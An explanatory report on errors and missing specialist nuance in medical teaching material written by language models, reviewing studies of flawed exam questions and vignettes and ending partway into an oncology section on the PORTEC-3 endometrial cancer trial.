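# Accuracy and missing specialist nuance in medical teaching material written by language models, with examples from oncology and neurology

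## What do teachers and students get from language models, and what can be wrong with it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best-known examples. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, medical teachers have used LLMs to draft exam questions, patient cases and lecture notes, and students have asked them to explain material they do not understand. The text usually reads well, but specialists who check it still find wrong details, outdated rules and missing exceptions.

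To write an answer, the program uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next piece, which is a word or part of a word. It picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the end and repeats the process. After "the patient has a wheeze and a tight", the word "chest" gets a high probability. The text the user supplies at the start, called the prompt, can be a question, an instruction, a pasted lecture or a mixture. *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students* (Alazzawi and Lam, 2026) quotes a student who names a topic, asks the program to "make some test questions" and specifies the difficulty and style.

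Many products now search the web or a set of documents before they write, which gives the program better text to start from. But the program still writes by predicting text, so a fluent and coherent answer is not necessarily accurate, as Heydari and Alavi (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*.

### The material and the people who use it

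Teaching material here means text for training health professionals, not leaflets for patients. Multiple-choice questions are the obvious example. Each has an opening (the stem), one correct option and several wrong ones (distractors), often followed by an explanation of the answer. In medicine the stem is usually a vignette, a short written patient case. Teachers also use vignettes on their own for group discussion. *Faculty Perspectives on AI Integration in Anatomy Education* reports a survey answered by 30 anatomy teachers in the United Arab Emirates. Of these, 19 had used AI to generate quiz or exam questions and 15 had used it to draft slides, handouts or similar material.

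A simulation script sets out what a simulated patient feels, knows and will reveal. Traditionally, an actor plays the patient so that a student can practise. At the University of Texas Health Science Center at San Antonio, a chat program plays the patient instead, and AAMC's *AI in medical education*, a news article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, quotes part of the prompt. Staff instructed the program to offer no more than the student asks for, and added, "Do not make up information." This instruction may make the program less likely to invent details, but it doesn't add any medical knowledge.

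Students ask for explanations more than anything else. Feedback is the newest kind of material. At New York University's medical school, residents (doctors in specialist training) can submit their notes from patient visits to an AI tool and get comments back, according to AAMC's *Medical schools assign students a new coach*. The residents requested this because the school had too few staff to read the notes.

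Most students and teachers have at least tried these tools. Ninomiya, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Current Status of Generative Artificial Intelligence Utilization in Medical Education*, surveyed one Japanese medical faculty in April and May 2025 and found that 82.1% of 402 students and 73.4% of 350 teachers had used generative AI. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and use in teaching and training healthcare professionals*, a survey at a public university in California with 559 complete responses from January to March 2025, found that 91.1% of teachers and 81.4% of students used it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 7.9% of its respondents had received any formal training in generative AI.

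In *AI Tool Use Among Osteopathic Medical Students*, Brody, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) measured how much students use AI, not just whether they have tried it. They asked 71 students at two American schools to log their study time over three weeks in April and May 2025. The students used AI for 19% of that time. The share was about 31% in the two clinical years and 16% in the two years before. The most common purpose, reported by 53 students, was to get a simpler explanation of a difficult concept. The 71 were only 5.3% of the students invited, and those who already used AI may well have been more likely to sign up.

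### Material that a teacher checks, and answers that a student reads alone

Text from a language model can reach students directly or after a teacher has checked it. The University of Cincinnati tested the second route in a course on the blood system, using a tool that drafts practice questions from course content in the style of the US medical licensing examination. According to AAMC, the course director judged that 85% of the questions and answers met the examination's criteria. Almost three-quarters of the material then went to students, so the review filtered out more than a quarter. The 85% is one person's judgement of whether the questions suited the exam, so it does not measure medical accuracy alone.

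Students also use language models directly, with no teacher checking the output first. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez, 2026) describes students who ask an AI system before they turn to a teacher, textbook, guideline or search engine, which leaves any checking up to them. Xu, Speakman and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT*, surveyed students at 14 US medical schools in late 2024. Of the 157 who had used ChatGPT, nearly half cross-checked its answers no more than half the time.

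Beginners also find it harder to check answers. Alazzawi and Lam interviewed 15 students in London, all of whom could recall an outdated or made-up answer from ChatGPT. Many found that wrong answers sounded plausible unless they already knew the subject, and some avoided the program when learning the foundations of a topic. In AAMC's *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, calls the current tools "good enough to be useful, and not perfect enough to be entirely trusted". He argues that the right decision about AI for a practising doctor may be the wrong one for a trainee. He worries that trainees will skip the practice that builds skill, but his point also applies to accuracy, because a first-year student has much less knowledge than a practising doctor to test an answer against.

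Some schools have built tools that fall between the two routes. A program at Johns Hopkins University writes cases, lecture summaries and flash cards from the materials of one first-year course. A similar tool at the University of California, San Francisco works from lecture texts, students' notes and documents that the school has vetted. According to the AAMC, teachers at these schools check what goes into or comes out of the systems "to varying degrees". A student may therefore be the first person to read the generated text, even if a teacher has approved every source.

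### Five ways a passage can fail

Students who use these programs already report several kinds of fault. Herpin, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2026), in *A Student-Centered Approach Towards Implementing Large Language Models (LLMs) in Medical Education*, surveyed 103 students at two US medical schools in April 2025. Of these, 57 had met factually incorrect information, 48 had found the programs limited on highly specialised questions, and 28 had met outdated information. Fewer than one student in ten at either school replied, and a student can only report the errors that he or she noticed. Still, the answers show that "wrong" covers several different things. Five terms keep them apart:

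- A false statement is a claim that was never correct, such as a wrong dose or a wrong examination sign.
- An omission is something missing that changes what the learner should conclude.
- An outdated statement is a claim that was correct until a guideline, a staging system or a set of diagnostic criteria changed.
- An overgeneralisation is a claim that goes wider than its evidence, for example to all patients when the trial covered one group.
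- A hallucination is invented content that appears as fact, including references that do not exist.

Heydari and Alavi found that researchers use the last word variously for fabrication, any factual mistake, faulty reasoning and false citations, which makes their figures hard to compare. The narrow sense in the list is more useful to a teacher, because outdated rules and invented trials need different checks.

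The following paragraph on asthma contains all five faults, each marked with a letter. It is an invented example, not the output of any model.

> The diagnosis of asthma starts with a history of wheeze, cough or breathlessness that varies and is often worse at night (A). Salbutamol, the blue reliever inhaler, opens the airways by treating the inflammation in them (B). An adult with newly diagnosed asthma should begin with salbutamol alone and use it when symptoms appear (C). Depemokinab, a long-acting antibody, prevents attacks in people with asthma (D). After any change of treatment a yearly review is enough, as the Northmoor Inhaler Trial showed in 2021 (E).

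Sentence A is correct but incomplete. The British Thoracic Society (BTS), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and the Scottish Intercollegiate Guidelines Network (SIGN) issued a joint asthma guideline (BTS/NICE/SIGN, 2024). Under it, a doctor needs both a suggestive history and a supporting objective test to confirm the diagnosis, and records "suspected asthma" in the meantime. A student who reads only about the history will conclude that the history is enough.

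Sentence B is false. Salbutamol is a short-acting beta2 agonist, a drug that relaxes the muscle around the airways. These drugs do not treat the inflammation, as Hospital Healthcare explains in its account of the joint guideline, and patients need an inhaled steroid for that.

Sentence C was ordinary teaching for years and is now outdated. BTS/NICE/SIGN's *General principles of pharmacological treatment* (2024) rules out a short-acting reliever (the blue inhaler) without an inhaled steroid for people of any age with asthma. NICE (2025) instead recommends that newly diagnosed patients have an inhaler that combines a steroid with formoterol, a drug that opens the airways quickly and for longer. Practice is still catching up, and NICE announced only in May 2026 that people in England on a combination inhaler outnumbered those who rely on the blue one alone. Guidance can also change at different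 times in different places. The Global Initiative for Asthma (GINA), which publishes international recommendations, dropped reliever-only treatment for children in its 2026 update, according to limbic's *GINA axes SABA-only for children in 2026 update*, two years after the British bodies had ruled it out at every age.

Sentence D is an overgeneralisation, since the same GINA update lists depemokinab for severe asthma, which most people with asthma do not have. Sentence E is a hallucination because there is no Northmoor Inhaler Trial. Its advice is also wrong, since the guideline calls for a review 8 to 12 weeks after a patient starts or changes medicines, and the made-up trial makes that advice look better supported than it is. Eight of the 15 London students had come across references that did not exist.

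A non-specialist with a textbook and a search engine could catch the mistake about inflammation and the missing trial, but not the other three faults. Those are omissions of specialist nuance, meaning the conditions, exceptions and recent changes that a specialist would add to a general statement. The missing details are the test that must support the history, the change of first treatment, and the restriction to severe disease. The review *AI-Based Assessment Tools in Pharmacy Education* likewise describes AI-generated pharmacy exam questions as generally accurate in content but short on clinical nuance.

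People also lose nuance when they summarise. NICE's short summary of the guideline states that as-needed combination inhalers "should always be prescribed when asthma is first diagnosed". The full recommendations are narrower. BTS/NICE/SIGN's *Initial management of newly diagnosed asthma in people aged 12 and over* (2024) does not cover younger children, and it has a separate rule for patients whose symptoms are already bad.

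### True sentences that teach the wrong thing

That separate rule is enough to produce a passage with no false sentence in it and a wrong lesson. This example is invented as well:

> A 19-year-old woman with newly diagnosed asthma wakes wheezing on most nights. In people aged 12 and over, treatment of newly diagnosed asthma usually starts with a low-dose combination inhaler that the patient uses when symptoms appear. The doctor should review the response after 8 to 12 weeks.

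Every sentence agrees with the guideline, but the student will conclude that this woman should use her inhaler only when symptoms appear, which is the wrong starting treatment for her. She regularly wakes at night, which the guideline gives as an example of being highly symptomatic. BTS/NICE/SIGN recommend that such patients start on low-dose maintenance and reliever therapy, using the same combination inhaler every day and for relief. Using it only when needed can be considered later, once her asthma is under control.

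The two sentences are each correct but misleading together. A reader of a teaching case assumes that the rule in the second sentence applies to the patient in the first, and the text doesn't mention that she is an exception. A reviewer who compares each sentence with the guideline will therefore find no error. To catch it, the reviewer has to work out what a student would do for this patient after reading the case, and compare that with the guideline.

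The order of decisions can mislead students in the same way. Bantidos, Dafli and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Ratings of AI-Generated and Expert-Reviewed ... Virtual Cardiology Patient Scenarios*, point out that an error in an interactive case can change which decisions come first, as well as individual facts. For example, a simulation script might open with a patient in a severe asthma attack, have the student choose a long-term inhaler, and reach the treatment of the attack only at the end. Even if each decision is right on its own, the student has practised leaving the urgent one until last.

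When a multiple-choice question mishandles an exception, the marking can be unfair. If the stem leaves out the night waking, students cannot tell whether the patient is an exception, and both the as-needed inhaler and the daily one are defensible answers. If the stem includes the night waking but the answer key still gives the as-needed inhaler, students who know the exception lose the mark.

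## What errors do reviewers find in generated teaching material, and how often?

Ouyang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CaseMaster*, interviewed six medical educators before building a tool for practising oral case presentations, in which a doctor describes a patient to colleagues. All six thought LLMs could help with this training, but several doubted the programs' specialist knowledge. One, who had guided junior students for more than five years, said LLMs "sometimes miss the crucial nuances" in fields "like oncology or neurology", and that the result can be misleading or shallow. Another said the programs give a quick outline but often get the details slightly wrong.

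The tool runs on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Three senior educators checked its output on four patient cases. They agreed on a query and a marking criterion for each of eight tasks, then each scored the answers from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored highest for defining medical terms, averaging 0.95. It scored 0.87 for picking out key facts, 0.83 for explaining examples in detail and 0.82 for recommending literature. Its lowest score was 0.80, for the plausibility of its recommendations.

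Where the educators gave low scores, they noted omissions and overgeneralisations. Detailed explanations sometimes omitted rare complications, literature recommendations left out nuances in recent guidelines, and some advice was slightly too general for active patients. In the definitions, they noted only small differences of phrasing.

These results are consistent with the complaint about nuance, but they do not test the remark about oncology and neurology, because every patient came from an orthopaedics department. Four cases are too few to show that the gap of 0.15 between two tasks would appear in a larger test. An average of 0.80 could mean that every answer was slightly off, or that most were right and one was badly wrong.

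CaseMaster also marks students' presentations against a reference answer. The researchers read all 112 marks it gave to eight presentations and found three minor errors, such as a laboratory result marked as missing although the student had reported it. Marking against a reference answer is easier than writing about a patient without one.

### The faults that recur across 72 studies

*Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review of studies in which an LLM wrote vignettes, vignette-based questions, or simulation scripts. Two people screened each of the 1,280 records from a May 2026 search of seven databases, and 72 studies qualified. The review maps what researchers have done but does not grade the quality of each study or combine the results into one error rate.

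Reviewers in these studies often judged the material accurate, particularly for common conditions and cases with a fixed structure. They praised the clear wording, and many found that the material suited the course's learning objectives. In one comparison, generated vignettes matched the objectives better than teachers' vignettes, with average scores of 3.0 and 1.25 respectively.

The number of studies that the review cites for each fault gives a rough idea of how widespread it is. Omissions were by far the most widely reported, with seventeen studies describing incomplete patient histories or missing clinical details. Nine studies reported drug errors or inaccurate treatment recommendations, and six reported contradictory diagnoses or unsuitable investigations. Seven found questions with several correct answers, an ambiguous answer or a wrong one. Only two reported hallucinations. These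 are numbers of studies, not of errors, and a study can only report faults that its reviewers looked for.

*Guiding student use of generative AI in undergraduate pharmacology* (2026) gives an example of a harmful omission. A case about a patient with high blood pressure does not mention asthma, kidney function, pregnancy or other medicines, each of which can make a common blood-pressure drug unsafe. A student who practises on such cases learns to choose a drug without asking about these factors.

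Reviewers also found many cases shallow. Eight studies in the review reported questions that only tested recall or were too easy for the students. Some were pseudovignettes, questions that follow a patient's story but that students can answer without reading the story. Reviewers of the cases described generic patients, implausible examination findings and illnesses that developed on an unrealistic timeline.

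Generated patients also differ from real ones as a group. Zouakia and colleagues found four studies that statistically compared the characteristics of generated patients. In large samples, the mix of patients did not match the real distribution of diseases, and groups stereotypically associated with a disease appeared too often. One team let the model write its own prompt, which changed the ethnic mix but did not bring it closer to the real figures. These mismatches are a problem of accuracy as well as fairness, because students use cases to learn who gets a disease.

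This list mostly describes what older models write in reply to a simple request. In 59 of the 72 studies behind it, the researchers gave the model only a prompt, with no guideline, textbook chapter or sample case to work from. Forty studies used models from the GPT-4 family and 21 used the older GPT-3.5 family, while only two used the GPT-5 family. In 29 studies the model produced ten items or fewer, and 42 studies relied on a panel of no more than ten experts. Small samples like these can show that a fault exists, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs, especially if it is rare.

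### How many items are flawed

Some studies counted flawed items, but their reviewers counted different things. *Advantages and pitfalls in utilizing artificial intelligence for crafting medical examinations* describes a test from March and April 2023 in which GPT-4 wrote an exam from an existing template and specialists checked the questions without knowing their source. *Prompting the Question* (2026) covers anatomy and embryology questions from ChatGPT 4.0. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, Ould Ismail, Ma and colleagues (2026) had experts decide whether to keep, edit or discard questions GPT-4 wrote for pathology residents. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence in thoracic surgery internship education*, Dal (2025) asked a panel of thoracic surgeons to look for errors in an exam written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7.

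Two more studies tested longer material. *Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations* (2026) is about an exam in which students move between short practical tasks, often with a simulated patient. In *Evaluating large language models for pharmacotherapy simulations*, Farrag, El-Zeiny and Ali (2026) had four models run practice cases on drug treatment, with one session for each pharmacy student.

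| Study | Model | Material | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Advantages and pitfalls* | GPT-4 | 210 exam questions | 1 false, about 15% in need of revision |
| Ould Ismail and colleagues | GPT-4 | 260 pathology questions | 66 discarded, 86 edited |
| *Prompting the Question* | ChatGPT 4.0 | 300 anatomy and embryology questions | 60 inaccurate |
| Dal | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20 thoracic surgery questions | 8 with a major error, 1 with a minor error |
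| *Examination stations* | GPT-4o | 5 exam stations | 4 not ready to use |
| Farrag and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V2 | 103 simulation sessions | 50 below the pass standard |

The share of flawed items ranges from 0.5% to 80%, and much of that spread comes from what each team counted as a flaw. The 2023 exam had one false question in 210, but specialists wanted changes to about 15% of the questions, for reasons including outdated terms and mistakes related to a patient's age, sex or location.

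Ould Ismail and colleagues recorded why reviewers discarded 66 of 260 questions. Reviewers found 28 of these too easy or too hard, and 21 had the wrong focus for the course or repeated other questions. Only 14, about 5% of all 260, had technical problems, and seven of those did not list the correct answer as an option. But the reviewers also corrected mistakes in questions they kept. One wrote that a question's answer was "totally incorrect as initially written", so the share of questions with a factual error was higher than 5%.

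The results of this study also varied by subject. Reviewers kept 54 of 90 questions on molecular pathology unchanged, but discarded 25 of 60 on clinical microbiology. Ould Ismail and colleagues suggest that this is because molecular pathology has written rules for classifying genetic variants, which a model can reproduce, while microbiology depends on patterns of drug resistance that change and differ by region. This is plausible, but differences in how strict the reviewers were could also explain the results, because a single expert judged most of the questions.

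Dal's panel used a stricter definition, counting an error as major only if it made the question invalid. Three questions had two correct options, three had the wrong answer marked as correct, and two rested on false information and offered no correct option. Five of the ten questions the reviewers rated harder had a major error, compared with three of the ten they rated easier. Both questions on lung cancer had major errors. The panel found no errors in a 20-question exam written by a thoracic surgeon, although Dal does not mention hiding each exam's source from the panel. With only 20 questions, the true rate of major errors for this model and prompt could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%.

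*Prompting the Question* shows that changing guidelines cannot explain every error, because it found errors in anatomy questions, and the facts of anatomy rarely change. ChatGPT 4.0 wrote 50 questions for each of six organ systems. It wrote 45 accurate questions each for the muscles and skeleton, the digestive system and the nervous system, but only 38 for the urinary system, 34 for the respiratory system and 33 for the heart and blood vessels. A teacher who found the model reliable on muscles would have been wrong to trust it equally on the heart.

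Models have more chances to make mistakes in longer material, whose parts also have to agree with each other. Teachers judged all five of their colleagues' exam stations ready to use, but only one of GPT-4o's. The main problems were inaccuracies and marking grids that did not match the learning objectives. In some stations, the grid did not fit the patient's data or the instructions for the person playing the patient, so a student could lose marks for doing the right thing.

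Clinical accuracy was the weakest area in the simulations by Farrag and colleagues, which were all about leukaemia. Forty-three of the 103 sessions failed on accuracy and safety, compared with 19 on clinical reasoning and 18 on teaching design. Reviewers found drug errors in 41 sessions and departures from guidelines in 35. Nine sessions contained invented evidence, such as false trial results.

Generated feedback on students' work has similar problems. *Artificial intelligence-assisted feedback in pharmacology education* (2026) describes a custom version of GPT that commented on short written answers. Teachers had to change nearly half of the comments before students saw them, and the major errors left out critical safety information. The program also tended to mark slightly generously. CaseMaster did much better, with three minor errors in 112 marks, but the two figures are not directly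 comparable because teachers may change a comment for reasons other than an error.

### Whether newer models make fewer errors

Comparisons of older models suggest that more capable models write better questions. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (2026) combines earlier studies in a network meta-analysis, a method that compares several options even when no study tested all of them together. Questions written by ChatGPT 4 may be as good as those written by humans, while questions by ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 2 may be worse. The evidence for every outcome had very low certainty.

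In *Generating occlusion clinical cases with large language models*, Abozaed, Alshenaiber and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.8-Max each write 54 cases on occlusion, the way the upper and lower teeth meet, in August 2026. Two specialists, who did not know which model had written which case, rated them from 1 to 5. Clinical accuracy averaged 4.99 for Claude, 4.86 for Gemini and 4.83 for Qwen. All three models had a summary of a clinical guide to work from, so these scores do not show how well they would have done from a prompt alone.

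Damor, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026 on endodontics, the treatment of the inside of the tooth. The model wrote 30 questions from a detailed prompt, and the researchers used them all unedited. Two outside experts who did not know the source checked every question for accuracy and safety, and all 30 passed. The sample is too small to rule out occasional errors, since a model that got one question in ten wrong would still have about a 4% chance of writing 30 correct questions.

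Dal's exam, written by an earlier Claude model, had eight major errors in 20 questions. The difference from the newer model's none in 30 is too large to be due to chance, but the subjects, prompts and reviewers also differed, so the newer model may not account for all of the improvement. A fair test would give an old and a new model the same task and have the same specialists review both sets, which neither dental study did.

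The questions by Claude Sonnet 5 had other weaknesses, which showed only when 100 dental interns sat an exam that mixed them with 30 questions by teachers. Damor and colleagues class a question as too easy if more than 85% of the interns answer it correctly, which was true of 13 of the model's questions and three of the teachers'. In five of the model's questions, but none of the teachers', each wrong option attracted fewer than 5% of the interns. The model's questions were also worse at separating strong students from weak ones.

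Damor and colleagues suggest that teachers know which mistakes their students make and base wrong options on them. A good distractor is often an answer that would be right for a slightly different patient, so writing one requires the same knowledge of exceptions that specialists find missing elsewhere.

Recent models still make plain errors on harder clinical tasks. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery Cases* (2026) gave 42 new cases to GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. Claude proposed an unsafe plan in three cases, GPT-5 in five and Gemini in ten. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) covers 150 answers from each of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems. Four answers from ChatGPT-5.5, eight from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1 contained major factual errors.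 Neither study involved teaching material, but a student who pastes a case into a chat program and asks for a management plan gets the same kind of answer.

These results suggest that false statements have become less common in short, well-specified questions, but they do not show the same for treatment plans. They also provide little evidence about omissions, since an expert who checks whether a question is correct may not check what it leaves out.

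### What an average rating hides

Many studies report an average rating but no count of errors. In *Synthetic medical education in dermatology leveraging generative artificial intelligence*, Rao, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 in November 2023 for vignettes with explanations on 20 skin conditions. Three doctors rated them from 1 to 5, giving an average of 4.45 for agreement with scientific consensus and 1.6 for possible clinical harm, where 1 means a very low possibility. The doctors did not list factual errors separately, and the researchers write that the ratings captured these only "indirectly". Readers therefore cannot tell from the 4.45 average whether any of the 20 vignettes contained a false statement.

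An average score can make a set of vignettes with dangerous errors look better than a set with only small wording flaws. Suppose a reviewer rates 20 vignettes and gives 18 of them a 5, but gives two a 1 because they recommend a dangerous treatment. The average is (18 × 5 + 2 × 1) / 20 = 4.6, which is higher than the score in the dermatology study. If every vignette in another set had a small wording flaw but no medical error, the reviewer might give each one a 4, for an average of 4.0.

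The pathology study shows the same thing in real data. The 260 questions averaged 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy, and the 66 that reviewers discarded still averaged 4.2 for accuracy and 4.5 for clarity. This is partly because reviewers discarded many accurate questions for being too easy or off topic. But a teacher still cannot expect a cut-off such as "4 or above" to remove the questions that an expert would reject.

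Averaging also hides disagreement between reviewers, which matters most when only one of them knows the subject well. Rao and colleagues' panel had one dermatologist, an emergency doctor and a specialist in internal medicine. If the dermatologist noticed a subtle error and rated a vignette 2 while the other two rated it 5, the average would be 4. The researchers acknowledge that the other two doctors may have been less sensitive to diagnostic nuances. For specialist material, the lowest rating from a qualified reviewer can be more informative than the average.

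A total across several criteria can also hide serious errors. Abozaed and colleagues scored cases out of 30 by adding six ratings, for realism, accuracy, completeness, educational value, agreement with the guide and difficulty. A case with major clinical errors would get 1 for accuracy but could still score 26 if the other ratings were perfect. Farrag and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring a session to score at least 4 out of 5 on each of four points to pass on accuracy and safety, so good storytelling could not make up for a wrong drug. This rule partly explains why only about half of their sessions passed.

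In the study of vascular cases, the models had similar average scores (88.0% for Claude, 86.5% for GPT-5 and 83.5% for Gemini), and the differences were not statistically significant. Yet in the same answers, Gemini's plans were unsafe more than three times as often as Claude's. In the study of breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both had a median accuracy score of 4, the highest possible, although Gemini made twice as many major factual errors. A median can stay at the highest score even when errors lower the scores of almost half of the answers.

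For *Educational Utility of Clinical Vignettes Generated in Japanese by ChatGPT-4*, Takahashi, Shikino and colleagues (2024) asked 71 doctors to rate 18 vignettes, which gave 1,278 ratings. The doctors reported a clear error in the history or physical examination in 42 ratings, or 3.3%. This is a share of ratings, so it doesn't show how many vignettes had errors. One vignette could have had an error that 42 doctors noticed, or all 18 could have had one that only two or three doctors noticed. The number of reports for each vignette would distinguish these cases.

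Some faults are visible only when someone reviews the whole set of items. Rao and colleagues' reviewers gave an average of 1.52 for possible demographic bias, close to the lowest possible score. But 15 of the 20 patients were male, and the vignettes gave a race for only four, three white and one African American. A male patient in one vignette is not a sign of bias, so a reviewer who reads the vignettes one at a time has no reason to object.

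Ratings are only as dependable as the agreement between reviewers. Abozaed and colleagues measured this with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly about which cases are better and close to 0 when their scores have almost nothing in common. Their two specialists reached 0.30, which is poor. One likely reason is that almost all the scores were near the top of the scale, which left few real differences to agree on. With agreement this low, the small gaps between the three models in that study mean little. The reviewers of the GPT-4o exam stations agreed moderately, at 0.65.

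### What a small error rate means for a set of questions

Suppose a model improves until only 2% of its questions are flawed. A teacher who generates 50 questions would get one flawed question on average. The chance that all 50 are sound is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one flawed question is about 64%.

The chance that a set of 50 questions contains at least one flawed question depends strongly on the error rate. It is about 92% at an error rate of 5%, the share of the pathology questions that reviewers discarded for technical reasons. It is about 22% at 0.5%, the share of false questions in the 2023 exam. To bring it below 5%, the model could make no more than about one error in 1,000 questions.

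This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one flawed question doesn't change the chance of another. In practice errors can cluster, as they did in the anatomy questions on the heart. At the same overall error rate, clustering leaves more sets free of errors, but the sets that have errors tend to have several.

By the same arithmetic, small studies can miss rare faults. At an error rate of 2%, ten questions will all be sound about 82% of the time, so most studies of that size would find nothing wrong. In the review by Zouakia and colleagues, 29 of the 72 studies generated ten items or fewer. Even a set of 30, like the endodontics questions that all passed inspection, would have no errors 55% of the time at that rate. Spot checks can miss faults too. If one question in a set of 50 is flawed, a teacher who reads ten at random has only a one in five chance of finding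 it.

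## What do models get wrong in oncology?

One of the educators interviewed for CaseMaster named oncology as a field where LLMs miss crucial nuances. A statement about cancer treatment is usually correct only under certain conditions, which include:

- the stage of the cancer, meaning how far it has spread, and the edition of the staging rules, since a revision can move the same tumour to a different stage
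- biomarkers, which are measurable features of a tumour, such as a mutation, that help to predict how it will behave or which drugs will work
- the line of treatment, meaning whether this is the patient's first treatment or follows others
- the population of the trial behind the statement, because a result in one group may not hold in another
- the patient's fitness, including whether organs such as the kidneys can cope with the drugs

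Most research on LLMs in oncology tests how well they answer questions, not how well they write teaching material. Specialists found serious errors in two examples of LLM-written teaching material, the leukaemia simulations by Farrag and colleagues and the lung cancer questions in Dal's exam. Studies of question answering are weaker evidence about generated cases and exam questions, but they are still relevant because a model that lacks a clinical exception can't write it into a case unless the prompt supplies it.

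### One sentence about endometrial cancer

Endometrial cancer starts in the lining of the womb. Surgeons usually remove the womb, and some patients then have adjuvant treatment, which is treatment after surgery to lower the risk that the cancer returns. The following sentence is invented, not the output of any model, but it would look normal in a student's notes:

> Women with high-risk endometrial cancer should have chemotherapy as well as radiotherapy after surgery, because the PORTEC-3 trial showed that the combination improves survival.

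In the PORTEC-3 trial, researchers in seven countries randomly assigned 660 women between 2006 and 2013 to pelvic radiotherapy alone or to the same radiotherapy with chemotherapy. The chemotherapy was two cycles of cisplatin during radiotherapy, then four cycles of carboplatin and paclitaxel. Post, de Boer and colleagues (2025), in *Adjuvant chemoradiotherapy versus radiotherapy alone in women with high-risk endometrial cancer (PORTEC-3)*, report that 74.4% of the women who had chemotherapy were alive after ten years, compared with 67.3% of the others. That is about one more survivor for every 14 women who had chemotherapy. The invented sentence is therefore right about the trial's main result.

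Even this result depends on the date of the source. *Treatment of node-positive endometrial cancer* gives the first five-year survival figures, which were 81.8% with chemotherapy and 76.7% without it. That difference was not statistically significant, so a textbook from that time could correctly say that the trial had not shown longer survival.

The most important condition missing from the sentence is the tumour's molecular group. Pathologists now sort endometrial cancers into four groups. The first has abnormal p53, a protein that normally stops damaged cells from dividing. The second has a mutation in POLE, a gene involved in copying DNA. The third has lost the proteins that repair copying mistakes (mismatch repair deficient), and the fourth has no specific molecular profile. In *Molecular Classification of the PORTEC-3 Trial for High-Risk Endometrial Cancer*, León-Castillo, de Boer and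 colleagues (2020) tested stored tumour samples from the trial and compared the treatments within each group. Post and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten years of follow-up, using results for 411 of the 660 women.

| Molecular group | Women | Alive at 10 years with chemotherapy and radiotherapy | Alive at 10 years with radiotherapy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| p53 abnormal | 99 | 52.7% | 36.6% |
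| POLE-mutated | 51 | 100% | 96.4% |
| Mismatch repair deficient | 139 | 68.7% | 74.4% |
| No specific molecular profile | 122 | 81.2% | 74.1% |

Only the difference in the p53 abnormal group was statistically significant. In the mismatch repair deficient group, survival was lower with chemotherapy, but chance could easily explain the difference. The POLE-mutated and mismatch repair deficient groups made up 190 of the 411 women. The analysis found no clear benefit for either group, yet the invented sentence recommends chemotherapy for all 190.

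Stage also affects the size of the gain. In women with stage III disease, ten-year survival was 69.5% with chemotherapy and 56.1% without it, a gap nearly twice as large as in the trial as a whole. The trial used the 2009 staging rules of FIGO, the international federation of gynaecologists. "High-risk" also covers slightly different patients in PORTEC-3 and in the 2016 European guideline. PORTEC-3 accepted women with a high-grade stage I tumour that had entered small lymph or blood vessels, even if it had not grown deep into the muscle of the womb. The guideline, as *Prognostic refinement of NSMP high-risk endometrial cancers using oestrogen receptor immunohistochemistry* describes it, required deep growth for high-grade stage I tumours of the common endometrioid type.

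The sentence also omits fitness. Women could join the trial only if their kidneys, liver and bone marrow worked well enough for the treatment, and the researchers excluded anyone with moderate nerve damage or severe hearing loss. During treatment, 45% of the women who had chemotherapy had severe side effects, compared with 12% of those who had radiotherapy alone. Lasting numbness or tingling affected 6% of the chemotherapy group and 0% of the radiotherapy-only group.

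It would also be wrong to correct the sentence by writing that chemotherapy only helps women with p53 abnormal tumours. The researchers did not plan the molecular comparison when they designed the trial, and the groups were small. León-Castillo and colleagues tested whether the effect of chemotherapy really differed between the groups, and the result fell short of significance (P = 0.072 for survival without recurrence). Post and colleagues write that their own groups were too small for such a test. They also note that guidelines recommend chemotherapy with radiotherapy for stage III tumours that are mismatch repair deficient, even though the trial gives little sign that these patients benefit. A more careful version might be:

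> In the PORTEC-3 trial, adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy after surgery for high-risk endometrial cancer raised ten-year survival from 67% to 74%. The gain was largest in p53-abnormal tumours. Chemotherapy did not seem to help women with mismatch repair-deficient or POLE-mutated tumours, but these groups were too small to settle the question. The women in the trial were fit enough for chemotherapy, and adding it caused many more severe side effects than radiotherapy alone.

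This is about three times as long as the invented sentence, and it still leaves out oestrogen receptors, which seemed to matter in tumours with no specific profile. In that group, women whose tumours had the receptors had almost the same ten-year survival with and without chemotherapy (81.8% and 82.3%). Only 13 women in the group had tumours without the receptors, too few for a firm conclusion. A teacher has to decide how much of this a class needs. A second-year student may need to know only that the tumour's molecular group affects the choice of treatment, while an oncology trainee needs the figures.

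### What GPT-4 knew about the trial

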